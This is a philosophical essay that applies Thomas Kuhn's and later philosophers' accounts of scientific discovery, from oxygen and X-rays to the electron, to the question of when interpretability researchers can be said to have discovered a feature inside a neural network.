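# Kuhn's Account of Discovery and the Identification of Features in Neural Networks

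## Kuhn on discovery, and what a feature in a network is

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science, best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which popularised the word "paradigm". In a chapter on discovery, Kuhn argued that to discover a new sort of thing, scientists must recognise both that it exists and what it is, and that these two steps may happen years apart and be taken by different people. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, often seem to face a similar situation. They can measure a regular pattern inside a network, but can say what it stands for only later, or never. Whether the resemblance is real depends on exactly what Kuhn claimed and on what there is to find in a network.

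Kuhn set out his account of discovery in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* (1962), chapter VI of the book, though some papers, including Schindler's *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), give it as chapter IV. In his view, scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which is a body of accepted theory together with the methods, instruments and model solutions that go with it. Most of their work, which Kuhn called normal science, extends the paradigm and makes it more precise. Normal science does not aim at surprises, but they keep turning up. Kuhn thought the paradigm was the reason, since only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong.

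A discovery of this sort begins when a scientist notices an anomaly, a result that violates the field's expectations. Scientists then explore the anomaly, and the discovery is complete only when they have adjusted their theory enough to expect the anomalous result. Until then, Kuhn writes, "the new fact is not quite a scientific fact at all".

### Oxygen

Kuhn's main example is oxygen. In the early 1770s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they supposed burning bodies gave off into the air. In this theory, air that already held a lot of phlogiston could take up little more, so a candle soon went out in it. Air with less phlogiston than usual should keep a candle burning longer.

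The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele was the first of the claimants to prepare a fairly pure sample of the gas, but he published after others had announced it, and Kuhn leaves him aside. The next claimant was the English clergyman and chemist Joseph Priestley, who in 1774 heated red oxide of mercury, one of many solids whose "airs" he was collecting. He identified the gas that came off as nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after further tests, he changed his mind and described it as common air with less than its usual share of phlogiston. In France, Antoine Lavoisier began his own work after Priestley's 1774 experiments, possibly on a hint from Priestley. Early in 1775 Lavoisier reported that the gas was ordinary air, only purer and more breathable. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley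 never accepted.

Kuhn then tries to say who discovered oxygen and when, and finds that every answer fails. Priestley isolated the gas first, but his sample was impure, and if holding impure oxygen were enough, everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered it. His discovery would also be hard to date, because in 1774 he thought he had a familiar gas, and in 1775 he thought he had common air in an unusual condition. The same problem rules out Lavoisier in 1775. Lavoisier in 1777 is the natural choice, but even that is open to challenge, because he went on believing that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and that oxygen gas formed only when this principle united with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810, and caloric lingered until the 1860s, but oxygen had become a standard chemical substance long before either date. Kuhn concludes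 that oxygen was discovered no earlier than 1774 and by 1777 or shortly afterwards, and that any more exact date would be arbitrary. He leaves open how much of Lavoisier's account had to be right for the discovery to count.

More documents would not settle who discovered oxygen or when. Kuhn objects to the sentence "Oxygen was discovered" because it suggests a single act, such as seeing or touching, that one person performs at one moment, and the events of 1774 to 1777 were not such an act.

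Lavoisier had an advantage over Priestley because he already suspected that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere and that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory. He had recorded both beliefs in a sealed note left with the Secretary of the French Academy in 1772. He could therefore recognize the new gas as the part of the atmosphere that burning bodies absorb. Priestley had no such expectation, and Kuhn takes this to be the main reason why he could not see, to the end of his life, what Lavoisier saw in much the same experiment.

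A standard laboratory test also helped mislead Priestley and Lavoisier. To measure the "goodness" of a sample of air, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured the gas left over. Nitric oxide combines with oxygen, and the product dissolves in water, so good air shrinks more than bad. According to Kuhn, chemists had learned from experience that atmospheric air left one volume and that any other gas, or polluted air, left more. Each man ran the test on the new gas, got a residue close to one volume, and took the gas for a kind of common air.

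In modern terms, the single volume of nitric oxide ran out before the oxygen did. The gas left in the vessel was unused oxygen, whereas common air would have left mostly nitrogen, but the chemists measured only how much gas was left. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that four times as much nitric oxide left almost no gas. No chemist had argued that a gas could not behave as oxygen does, but by always using the same dose, they had committed themselves in practice to assuming that none did.

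### X-rays, fission and the Leyden jar

Scientists find it harder to notice expectations built into their equipment than to doubt a theory, as Lavoisier did. Kuhn's example is the discovery of X-rays. In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, the beams that a high voltage drives through a nearly empty glass tube, when he noticed a screen coated with barium platinocyanide glowing some distance away, although he had shielded the tube. Over the next seven weeks he found that whatever caused the glow travelled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and did not bend near a magnet. Kuhn does not date the discovery to the first glow, because at least one other investigator had seen such a glow and discovered nothing. Nor does he date it to the last week, because by then Röntgen was exploring a radiation he had already found. He says only that X-rays emerged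 in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December.

No accepted theory ruled out X-rays. Physicists already recognised visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation and could have added another kind. The news still shocked them, and Lord Kelvin at first called it an elaborate hoax. Kuhn attributes the shock to what X-rays implied for laboratory work. Many European laboratories had cathode ray equipment, and if Röntgen's tube gave off X-rays, so did theirs. Much of their finished work had therefore left out a variable that might matter, and physicists would now have to shield familiar apparatus with lead and repeat some experiments.

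Nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, went unrecognised for a related reason. Investigators who bombarded uranium expected to make other heavy elements, so they chose chemical tests suited to heavy elements. They also added barium to the solution to help separate the element they were looking for, and this hid the barium that the reaction produced. After almost five years of such work, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in 1939 that as chemists they ought to write barium where they had written radium. Barium was correct, but they said that as "nuclear chemists" with close ties to physics they could not yet bring themselves to make that leap.

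Kuhn argues that research would be impossible without standard tests and instruments. They narrow what researchers can find, but they also let researchers notice when a result differs from what they expected.

The Leyden jar, an early device for holding electric charge, comes from a field that had no paradigm yet. In the eighteenth century several theories of electricity competed, none of them very successful. One school took electricity to be a fluid, so experimenters tried to collect it in a bottle. They held a water-filled glass vial in one hand and touched the water to a conductor hanging from an electrostatic generator. When they took the vial away and touched the water with the other hand, they got a severe shock.

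The bottling worked because the experimenter's hand around the glass and feet on the ground together acted as an outer conducting layer, which was not the reason the electricians had supposed. They still had to learn that the jar needs a conductor outside as well as inside, and that the fluid is not really stored in the jar. The Leyden jar emerged somewhere in these investigations, many of which were Benjamin Franklin's. The same experiments forced a revision of the fluid theory, and that revision gave electricity its first full paradigm. So a rough theory can lead people to a discovery that is not quite the one they were looking for.

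### The playing cards

Kuhn thought the same pattern might be at work in perception itself, and he took his evidence from psychology. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a set fraction of a second. Each student saw five cards, of which one to four had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The experimenters showed each card three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to 1,000, and stopped when the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

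The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but at 1,000 milliseconds they still missed about a tenth of the trick cards.

Before they got a trick card right, most of the students saw it as a normal card and were not puzzled. All but one of the 28 did this at some point, for example by calling a red six of spades the six of spades or the six of hearts. Half of them described the red trick cards as an in-between colour, such as purple, rusty black, or black in red light. Others eventually could not organise what they saw, and one was not sure that it was a playing card. Practice with trick cards lowered the average threshold from 360 milliseconds, when a trick card was the first card of any kind that a student saw, to 230 after one earlier trick card and 84 after two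 or three. Earlier practice with normal cards did not help.

Bruner and Postman conceded that their design did not cleanly separate skill at the task from readiness for trick cards, though practice with normal cards did not help, which is some evidence that skill was not the main factor. A 2011 re-examination by Horner and Tung casts more doubt on their reading. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome of that study as mixed and quotes the verdict that the findings "are inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

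This is more of a problem for the psychology than for the history. Kuhn offered the experiment "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind", and if the second reading fails, the historical evidence on oxygen and X-rays is unaffected. The analogy is also limited because scientists, unlike the experiment's subjects, can look for as long as they like, as Schindler points out in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*. Scientists are slow to discover anomalies because normal science does not look for them.

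### Two orders of discovery

Scientists observed oxygen and X-rays before they understood them, but sometimes the understanding comes first. In a 1962 article in *Science*, published the same year as the book, Kuhn used this difference in order to distinguish two classes of discovery. He did not carry the distinction over clearly into the book, and few philosophers took it up. Schindler revived it in *Scientific Discovery* (2015) and supplied the names. He calls establishing that something new exists or occurs the discovery-that, and arriving at an at least partly correct account of what it is the discovery-what. In a that-what discovery, such as oxygen, scientists observe the thing first and understand it later. In a what-that discovery, they conceive of it first and observe it later. Kuhn's examples of the second class were radio waves, the neutrino and the chemical elements that Mendeleev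 predicted from gaps in the periodic table. Schindler adds the Higgs boson, a particle that Peter Higgs and others predicted in 1964 and that experimenters at CERN found in 2012.

Schindler argues that the Leyden jar was not a what-that discovery, even though the idea of bottling a fluid came before the shock. The idea was false, so it guided the search but was not part of what the electricians discovered.

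According to Kuhn's article, as Schindler quotes it, a historian can say when and where a what-that discovery happened unless records are missing. That-what discoveries have no benchmarks to show when they are complete, and the questions of who made them and when often have no answer, even with every record available. What-that discoveries can also be slow. The Higgs boson was detected nearly fifty years after it was predicted. But Kuhn was counting from the first observation, and by then the physicists at CERN already knew what they were looking for, unlike Priestley.

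Schindler has defended this way of counting by arguing that without an observation there is only an unconfirmed prediction, not a discovery. More recently, Schindler has called the choice of starting point somewhat arbitrary and has instead emphasized how uncertain scientists are about what a thing is when they first observe it. That seems the better test, because it does not depend on when the discovery is said to begin.

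Kuhn did not claim that every discovery falls neatly into one class, and he was unsure how to classify the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Carl Anderson observed it in 1932 without much guidance from theory. At about the same time, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini obtained evidence for it with the help of Paul Dirac's equation, which had predicted antimatter, but they published after Anderson. Schindler concludes that Anderson made a that-what discovery and Blackett and Occhialini made a what-that discovery, so no third class is necessary. Since the particle was the same in both laboratories, the order depends on the investigators and the ideas available to them.

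Some broader evidence for the scheme comes from Schindler, who reviewed the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024 and found that the discoveries among them fit both the requirement of two recognitions and the division into two orders. But prize committees work with hindsight, so this is better evidence of what physicists accept as a complete discovery than of how distinct the two halves were during the work.

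Kuhn distinguishes discovering that something exists from discovering what it is, but he treats observation and conceptualisation as "inseparably linked" in discovery, so the first is not finished before the second begins. Among the features common to all his examples, he lists the "gradual and simultaneous emergence of both observational and conceptual recognition". He allows that discovering that and discovering what can occur together in an instant, but only where all the relevant categories are ready in advance, and then, he says, the phenomenon is not of a new sort.

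Priestley's work in 1774 illustrates the link. He had oxygen in a vessel, but he called it by the wrong name and did not believe it was anything new. To establish that a thing is new, one must judge that it is none of the things already known, which is already a thin judgement about what it is. So a that-what discovery usually begins with something less than a discovery-that, such as a glow on a screen or an odd residue, which becomes evidence of a new thing only as people begin to form some idea of the thing.

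Schindler describes a case from geology that shows the same dependence at a later stage. In 1958 Ronald Mason, working with Arthur Raff, reported long north–south bands of magnetic anomaly on the floor of the eastern Pacific. The magnetism was stronger than expected in some bands and weaker in others. The early models accounted for the strong bands and ignored the weak ones. In 1963 Fred Vine, Drummond Matthews and Lawrence Morley explained the pattern. Molten rock wells up along the ocean ridges and hardens into new sea floor, which preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. Because the field reverses every so often, the floor carries alternating stripes. Schindler credits Mason and Raff with discovering that the pattern exists, yet they left out half of it because nothing in the geology of the day gave the weak bands any importance. People who detect a real phenomenon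 can still be wrong about what belongs to it until somebody understands what it is.

The two halves of a discovery can therefore be distinguished in analysis and by their order in time. A historian can ask how far each recognition had progressed by a given date and which was ahead, but this does not imply that either could have progressed without the other.

### Neurons, activations and directions

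Kuhn wrote about the discovery of oxygen, X-rays and the Leyden jar. Applying his account to neural networks extends it, and first requires some idea of what a researcher can observe in a network.

A neural network is a long arithmetical procedure. Its input is a list of numbers that represents something such as a sentence or a picture. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones by multiplying, adding and applying a simple fixed rule. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers, adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good. So the people who build a network can read every number in it and still not know how it works. Interpretability researchers, unlike Priestley, who struggled to get a pure sample, have a complete and exact record of their material, but they have trouble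 telling which parts of it belong together.

A neuron is one unit of a network. For each input, it outputs a single number, called its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that part of a network produces while processing an input.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the network is reading short requests. The numbers below are invented.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Strength along (0.8, −0.6) |
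|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you pass the salt, please?" | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| "Pass the salt." | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "Would you kindly close the door?" | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| "Close the door." | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Neither neuron alone separates the polite requests from the blunt ones. Neuron 1 is more active for "Close the door." than for the polite request for salt. Neuron 2 is least active for one polite request, but more active for the other than for "Pass the salt." Multiplying neuron 1's activation by 0.8 and neuron 2's by −0.6, then adding the results, gives 4 or 5 for the polite requests and 0 for the blunt ones. For the first sentence, the sum is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4, and for the second it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

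The pair (0.8, −0.6) is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across activations whose strength on a given input anyone can measure. The name comes from geometry, because if one plots the two activations as a point on a graph, the pair defines a line, and the strength is how far along that line the point lies. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and the arithmetic is the same.

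The four measurements fit several descriptions of this direction. It could represent politeness, but both polite sentences also contain a question mark, are longer than their blunt partners, and begin with a word like "could" or "would". To choose among these descriptions, a researcher would have to try new inputs, such as "Is it raining?" or a polite request with no question mark.

Before naming a direction, a researcher has to show that it is a thing in its own right. Infinitely many other directions can be defined on the same two neurons, and each gives a number for every input. The direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, gives 3, 5, 10 and 10 for the four sentences. The table does not show whether the later layers of the network use either direction. A researcher who has only measured a direction is in a similar position to Priestley in 1774, who had a gas in his vessel but had not yet shown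 that it was a distinct substance.

### Why the meaning of "feature" is disputed

Researchers usually call what they hope to find in a network a "feature". As a first approximation, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) says that a feature involves a correspondence between some aspect of a network's internals and some external condition, and that the network relies on this correspondence to carry out a task. Early researchers on image networks suggested that single neurons might correspond to such conditions, one to red, say, and another to vertical edges. Many now suppose that features lie along directions that spread over many neurons and partly overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition.

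Williams and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind distinguish these as the vehicle of a representation and its content. In the example above, the vehicle would be the pair (0.8, −0.6), and the content would be politeness, if that turns out to be the right reading.

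The difference between the two usages matters for applying Kuhn because they give different answers to whether detection can come before naming. If a feature is a vehicle, a researcher can in principle find one and show that the network depends on it without yet knowing its content. That would fit the pattern of a that-what discovery. If a feature is a property of the input, finding one already means knowing which property it is, so detection cannot come first. Some of the apparent ease with which interpretability researchers find features first and name them later may come from switching between the two senses. A broader definition counts as a feature any property of the input or of the computation that a network is held to represent. This allows for features that match nothing in the input, but it still defines a feature as something represented, so the difficulty remains.

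A second dispute is over what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a component represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the inputs that activate the component, its effects on the network's behaviour, the examples the network was trained on, or its relations to other components. Other philosophers appeal to a match in structure between the network's activity and the domain it represents. A researcher who thinks inputs determine content could label a direction after looking at enough sentences, while one who thinks effects determine it would have to change the direction's strength as the network runs and see how the output changes.

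The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann pressed this second demand against claims that researchers had located a language model's beliefs. They argued that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system also uses it in ways that suit its content. In later experiments, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark took steps to test for such use by intervening on the network. The demand seems right for features too, because the direction in the invented table carries information about politeness, or about question marks, whether or not the network uses it.

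The third disagreement concerns whether a network has one correct set of features. Some researchers write of finding the "true" features, or of carving a network at its joints. Williams and colleagues doubt that there need be a single correct division. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these levels is real. On this view, a way of dividing up a network should be judged by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control, and the best division may differ from one purpose to another. Williams and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into items from a learned dictionary. Depending on the researcher's settings, these tools yield more items or fewer, finer ones or coarser, and researchers have no principled way to choose. This is a defect if there is one true set of features, but otherwise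 the different dictionaries may simply suit different purposes.

Pluralism of this kind would weaken the parallel with oxygen but not destroy it. Chemists did not have to specify a purpose before asking whether oxygen was a separate gas, and Kuhn's account, as Schindler reads it, chiefly concerns natural kinds, the categories that exist in nature itself. A direction in one trained network may have no counterpart in another. Still, once a researcher has settled on a way to divide up a network, nobody gets to choose whether a given direction is strong on some inputs and weak on others, or whether altering it changes the output.

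The closer precedent may be the Leyden jar. It too was a manufactured object, and it came out of a field without a settled theory. People often describe this kind of research on networks the same way, and Williams and colleagues report that the usual word is "pre-paradigmatic". The electricians thought of electricity roughly as a fluid, and they had a vial that gave strong shocks. They did not yet know which parts of the arrangement mattered, or that the hand of the person holding the vial was one of them.

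## How much must be understood before something counts as discovered

Kuhn denied that Priestley discovered oxygen and hesitated to credit Lavoisier. In both cases he assumed, without saying so, that discovering something requires a correct account of it. Schindler points out that this assumption is awkward for Kuhn, who also held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no neutral standard for comparing them. Without such a standard, it is hard to say that Lavoisier's account was more correct than Priestley's. The account also cannot need to be entirely correct, since Kuhn dates the discovery to a time when Lavoisier was still partly wrong. In 2001 the philosopher Robert Hudson complained that Kuhn never says how correct the account must be, which Schindler calls the problem of correctness.

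The same problem comes up in interpretability, where researchers usually have an incomplete idea of what a direction responds to. The electron is a good test of the answers philosophers have offered, because many people observed its effects before anyone understood them, and J. J. Thomson, who usually gets credit for the discovery, was wrong about much of what he had found.

### Thomson and the electron

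When a high voltage drives a current through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out, the glass glows green. From the 1850s physicists studied the cathode rays that cause the glow. Most British physicists thought the rays were negatively charged particles, while most German physicists thought they were waves. Magnets bent the rays, as they would bend a stream of charged particles. But in 1883 Heinrich Hertz tried to bend them with an electric field and failed.

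J. J. Thomson, at Cambridge, found out why earlier experiments had failed to bend cathode rays with an electric field. He explained in his 1906 Nobel lecture, reproduced in Le Moyne College's *Discovery of the Electron*, that the rays make any gas left in the tube conduct electricity, and the conducting gas shields them from the field. The rays bent when he used a better vacuum.

Thomson then adjusted an electric field X and a magnetic field H until their effects cancelled and the ray went straight. A particle with charge e and speed v feels a force Xe from the electric field and Hev from the magnetic field, so when the two balance, v = X/H. With only the electric field on, the particle accelerates sideways, moving a distance d as it travels a length l of tube. From d, Thomson calculated the ratio of charge to mass, e/m = 2dv²/(Xl²). It was about 1,700 times the ratio for a hydrogen ion,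 and it stayed the same whatever gas was in the tube and whatever metal the electrodes were made of. In 1899 he measured the charge separately and found it about equal to that of a hydrogen ion, so the particle's mass was about 1,700 times smaller than the ion's.

Thomson concluded that these "corpuscles", as he called them, were pieces of atoms. According to the American Physical Society, a distinguished physicist who heard him lecture on them thought he was "pulling their legs". But Thomson wrongly believed that atoms contained only corpuscles and that corpuscles had no wave-like properties.

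Also in 1897, Walter Kaufmann measured the same ratio by the same method. He too found that it did not depend on the gas, but he concluded that the rays could not be particles, presumably because each known kind of ion had its own ratio.

### Four answers

The philosopher Peter Achinstein, whose view *Scientific Discovery* discusses, requires the least understanding. On his account, a discoverer must be the first in some group to know that the thing exists, and must know it from observing the thing or its direct effects. The thing has to be real, but the discoverer can be wrong about much of it. Thomson knew that cathode rays contain charged particles much smaller than molecules. Those particles are electrons, so he knew of things that are electrons, whatever else he believed about them.

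Schindler objects that Hertz, Perrin and several others observed effects of electrons before Thomson, and that Achinstein does not explain why they fail to qualify as discoverers. Achinstein could reply that some of them did not know that the particles existed. Kaufmann, for example, observed the effect but did not believe in the particles. But this reply leads to Schindler's other objection. Nobody can see that a ray consists of charged particles smaller than molecules. Thomson inferred this as the best explanation of what he saw, and to do so he needed some idea of what the rays were. The requirement to know that the thing exists therefore already includes a discovery-what.

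Hudson requires the discoverer to have some understanding of the thing discovered, but that understanding need not be true. The discoverer needs a "base description", which is good enough to pick the thing out in normal circumstances, and must show that something real and new fits it. Hudson's example is the giant Canadian nickel near Sudbury, Ontario, which tells drivers what town they are in, although moving it to Toronto would not turn Toronto into Sudbury. On this view, Priestley discovered oxygen, unless Scheele discovered it first. Priestley's belief in phlogiston doesn't matter, because he could describe oxygen as a very breathable part of common air in which things burn well, and he could produce some.

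Schindler thinks the electron refutes Hudson's view. "Whatever makes the glass glow green" is a usable description, and anyone with a discharge tube could point to the glow. If that were enough for discovery, Julius Plücker would have discovered the electron in 1858, which nobody believes. Hudson might reply that the glow picks out the beam and not the particles in it. But a description that picked out the particles would have to mention something like their charge and mass, which would bring Hudson's view close to Schindler's.

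Schindler keeps Kuhn's demand for a correct account but limits it. A discoverer must observe the thing or its direct effects, and must correctly identify enough of its essential properties to tell it apart from everything else known at the time. In 1897 physicists knew of no other negatively charged particle smaller than an atom, so Thomson had identified enough of the electron's properties to count as its discoverer. Someone who detected a particle today and knew only that its charge was negative would not have discovered a new one, because it might be a muon or a tau. Schindler dates the discovery of the Higgs boson to March 2013 for the same reason. In July 2012 the physicists at CERN had a particle that fitted both the standard theory and some of its rivals, and they still had to measure its spin and parity.

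This standard also correctly implies that Kaufmann did not discover the electron, since he measured the right charge-to-mass ratio but did not take it for a property of a particle. Hudson's account has more difficulty ruling him out, because that ratio would identify electrons in almost any setting.

The weak point is the word "essential". Duerr and Holmes Mills (2025), in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, object that philosophers disagree about what essential properties are, and that the things biologists and geologists study may not have any. Schindler anticipated this in a note, inviting sceptics to use their own notion of a natural kind, as long as some properties are enough to distinguish the thing from others. Duerr and Holmes Mills doubt that this weaker version can support his sharp distinction between correct and incorrect accounts. Still, the electron case requires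 only the comparison with known alternatives, which does not depend on a theory of essences.

Duerr and Holmes Mills define a discovery by what it does for a field. It must pose or solve a well-defined problem, have enough evidence behind it, and either extend, deepen or correct what people know or add something wholly new. They see no reason why observation and understanding must occur together. They count the discovery of the electron as several discoveries. Robert Millikan's oil drop experiment, which established a smallest unit of charge, was an empirical discovery, and Paul Dirac's theory, which accounted for the electron's spin, was a theoretical one. A third kind connects a theory with observations, as when quantum electrodynamics predicted the electron's magnetic behaviour with great accuracy.

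Their account is generous, and how strict it is depends on how much evidence is enough, which they leave to the historian. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced a pattern in the sky that seemed to come from gravitational waves in the early universe, but it came from dust in the Milky Way. A historian who used the standards of the first excited reports might have to count this as a discovery of gravitational waves.

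Some of this disagreement is about the word "discovered". All five philosophers could accept the same history of what Plücker, Kaufmann and Thomson saw and believed, and still differ over who discovered the electron. They differ more substantially over whether an observation without an adequate account is an achievement in its own right. Duerr and Holmes Mills say it can be, but add that such an observation calls for an explanation, so they are closer to Kuhn than they first appear.

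### What the Nobel Prizes can show

In a 2025 study, Schindler tried to test Kuhn's account quantitatively, using the Nobel Prizes in physics. The committee honoured 71 separate achievements between 1972 and 2024, and 33 were discoveries of a natural kind or of a new property of one. Schindler classed 19 as that-what discoveries and 14 as what-that discoveries. He then read how the Nobel Foundation's documents described each one, and a second coder checked the results.

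| | That-what (19) | What-that (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Described as surprising | 19 | 1 |
| Described as expected | 0 | 13 |
| Described as revolutionary | 14 | 7 |
| Median gap between the two halves | 1 year | 38 years |

The words "surprising" and "expected" match the two classes almost perfectly. "Revolutionary" does not, since Kuhn thought of what-that discoveries as normal science, but the documents describe half of them as revolutionary. Schindler explains the difference in the gaps by the resources required. A new idea can require few, while the experiment that tests a prediction may need decades of engineering. Exceptions include superconductivity, which went unexplained for 46 years.

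Only one of the 33 prizes came before physicists had at least a partly correct account of what had been found. It went in 1987 to the discoverers of high-temperature superconductors, which physicists still cannot fully explain. Schindler takes the other 32 as support for the view that a discovery requires both finding something and understanding, at least partly, what it is.

The prizes are weak evidence that discovery requires understanding, because the committee may simply prefer results that physicists already understand. An unexplained effect can wait years for an explanation and enter the sample only then. Its absence until then does not show that nobody had discovered it. Schindler allows that the prizes may set a higher standard than ordinary science does. The same selection probably shortens the one-year gap between observation and explanation, because the sample excludes observations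 that nobody has yet explained, which would have the longest gaps.

It is also unsurprising that every discovery fell into one of the two classes. If each prize-winning discovery has an observation and a concept, one of them normally comes first, and Schindler splits longer chains into separate discoveries. The dates do not always determine the class, so some cases require judgment. James Bjorken predicted a pattern in the scattering of electrons in 1967, and experimenters at Stanford found it in 1968. It became the first strong evidence for quarks. Schindler reasonably counts this as a that-what discovery because the prediction had not guided the experimenters.

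The committee honoured experimenters and theorists together in only four of the 33 cases, although one might expect it to reward both if it thought a discovery needed both halves. Schindler answers that who deserves credit is a separate question from what physicists understood at the time of the award, and he criticises the committee for neglecting one side or the other.

The 1987 exception may be the most informative case. Schindler suggests that the committee asked for less explanation because superconductivity was already a familiar phenomenon. If so, how much understanding a discovery requires depends partly on how well established its broader category already is.

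### Data and phenomena

These accounts mostly treat observation as a single step. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, give a reason to divide it in two. They distinguish data, the readings an experiment yields, from phenomena, the stable effects for which the readings are evidence. Lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but nobody observes this directly. An experimenter takes many thermometer readings, which differ slightly, and estimates the melting point from their average. A theory of metals can explain the melting point but not why one reading came out a little high, because that also depends on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the experimenter's eyesight.

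Phenomena, unlike data, should be detectable by more than one method. In 1973 physicists at CERN found evidence for weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, in roughly 100 of about 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs. An American team found evidence for them in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward say that scientists will suspect an artefact when an effect appears in only one specialised body of data or changes greatly with the method of detection.

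So a discovery-that has two parts. A reading recurs, and then someone shows that something stable, beyond the measuring procedure, produces it. Hertz's failure to bend cathode rays shows why recurrence is not enough. Other experimenters could have repeated it many times with the same poor vacuum, and the cause would still have been the gas in the tube. Thomson's ratio illustrates the second part. He found it with different gases and electrodes, and later found the same corpuscles coming from hot metals and from metals under ultraviolet light.

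This division makes discovery-that more independent than Kuhn allowed. An experimenter can often show that readings are reliable without being able to explain the effect that produces them. But this independence is limited, since the physicists at CERN could pick out 100 photographs only because they had some idea of what a neutral current would look like.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can repeat an experiment on a neural network perfectly. The same input produces the same activations each time, so repetition is no evidence of anything beyond the arithmetic. For further evidence, researchers have to vary something, such as the set of inputs, the method of finding the direction, or the network itself.

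How much must be understood also depends on what one takes a phenomenon to be. Some philosophers identify phenomena with patterns in data sets, an interpretation that Apel (2011) rejects. On this view, a direction that activates strongly on polite sentences and weakly on blunt ones would already be a phenomenon. On Bogen and Woodward's own description, a researcher would still need to show that the pattern does not come from the choice of sentences or the method of measurement.

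### A label that only predicts

Suppose a researcher gives the label "polite requests" to a direction in a network, say (0.8, −0.6). One way to score a label is to test whether it predicts when the direction will be strongly active on new sentences, and this label does. The researcher still does not know whether or how the network uses the direction.

Hudson would accept this as a discovery most readily, because the label is a base description. The label could even be wrong and still identify the direction. If the direction actually tracks question marks, and most polite requests in the test sentences end with one, the label will pick it out in those sentences. It will fail on a different kind of text, just as the giant nickel would stop working as an identifier if someone moved it. Achinstein would require only good grounds for believing that a distinct thing exists, not a label. Accurate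 predictions alone do not supply those grounds, because every direction has some strength on every input.

On Schindler's view, the answer depends on what distinguishes one feature from another. A label that separates this direction from all the others known in the network may be enough if features differ only in the inputs that activate them. It is not enough if their effects matter too, because the same label would fit two directions that are strong on exactly the same sentences, even if one makes the network answer politely and the other makes it predict a question mark. Duerr and Holmes Mills could call the finding an empirical discovery if the evidence were good and the field learned something new from it. They would regard the direction's function as the problem that the discovery raises.

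A correct account of the effects may still be shallow, because it can give the same outputs as the network without matching the steps inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. The label "polite requests" is neither kind of explanation, since it covers only the inputs on which one direction is strong. Schindler's standard is the most useful of the four here because it requires a comparison with particular rivals rather than understanding in general. The result of that comparison can also change when researchers find new things that fit the old description, as happened in Thomson's case.

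### Whether a feature can be a natural kind

Schindler developed this standard for natural kinds, and parts of a trained network are at best doubtful examples of these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen things that researchers must posit to explain what they observe. But Thomson's corpuscles were the same whatever their source, whereas researchers can't assume that a direction in one network will also exist in another.

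Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, observes that if networks pick up real patterns in the world, networks with different designs should converge on similar representations. Culcu also classified five papers by their assumptions and found that three treat such structures as constructions and none treat them as existing independently in nature. Because one person classified only five papers, this is very weak evidence about the field.

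Ian Hacking proposed a different test of whether something is real. Franklin (1997), in *Are There Really Electrons?*, quotes his remark about electrons that "if you can spray them, then they are real". Hacking meant that physicists use what they know about electrons to build devices for investigating other things. Interpretability researchers can do something that looks similar by steering a network, raising or lowering a direction while it runs. But they can push on any direction, and a large enough push will often change the output. Steering can show that a direction has effects. To meet Hacking's test, researchers would have to know those effects well enough to use the direction to investigate something else.

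However, a discovery need not be of a natural kind. The Leyden jar was a manufactured object, and *Scientific Discovery* tentatively extends Kuhn's scheme to America, which is a single place. Columbus found that there was land but believed until he died that he had reached Asia. Amerigo Vespucci realised that it was a new continent. A direction in one network could be a discovery in this modest sense. Researchers can find out that it exists and what it does there without claiming that any other network has it. They would need evidence from many networks to claim that they had discovered a kind those networks share.

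Four questions therefore apply to any claim that researchers have discovered a feature:

1. What did they observe, and with what instrument? A neuron's activation, a direction and an item in a learned dictionary are different things to have found.
2. What ruled out an artefact? Repeating the same measurement on the same network cannot do so.
3. What account tells the thing apart from others? It has to exclude the likely alternatives, including others that are active on the same inputs.
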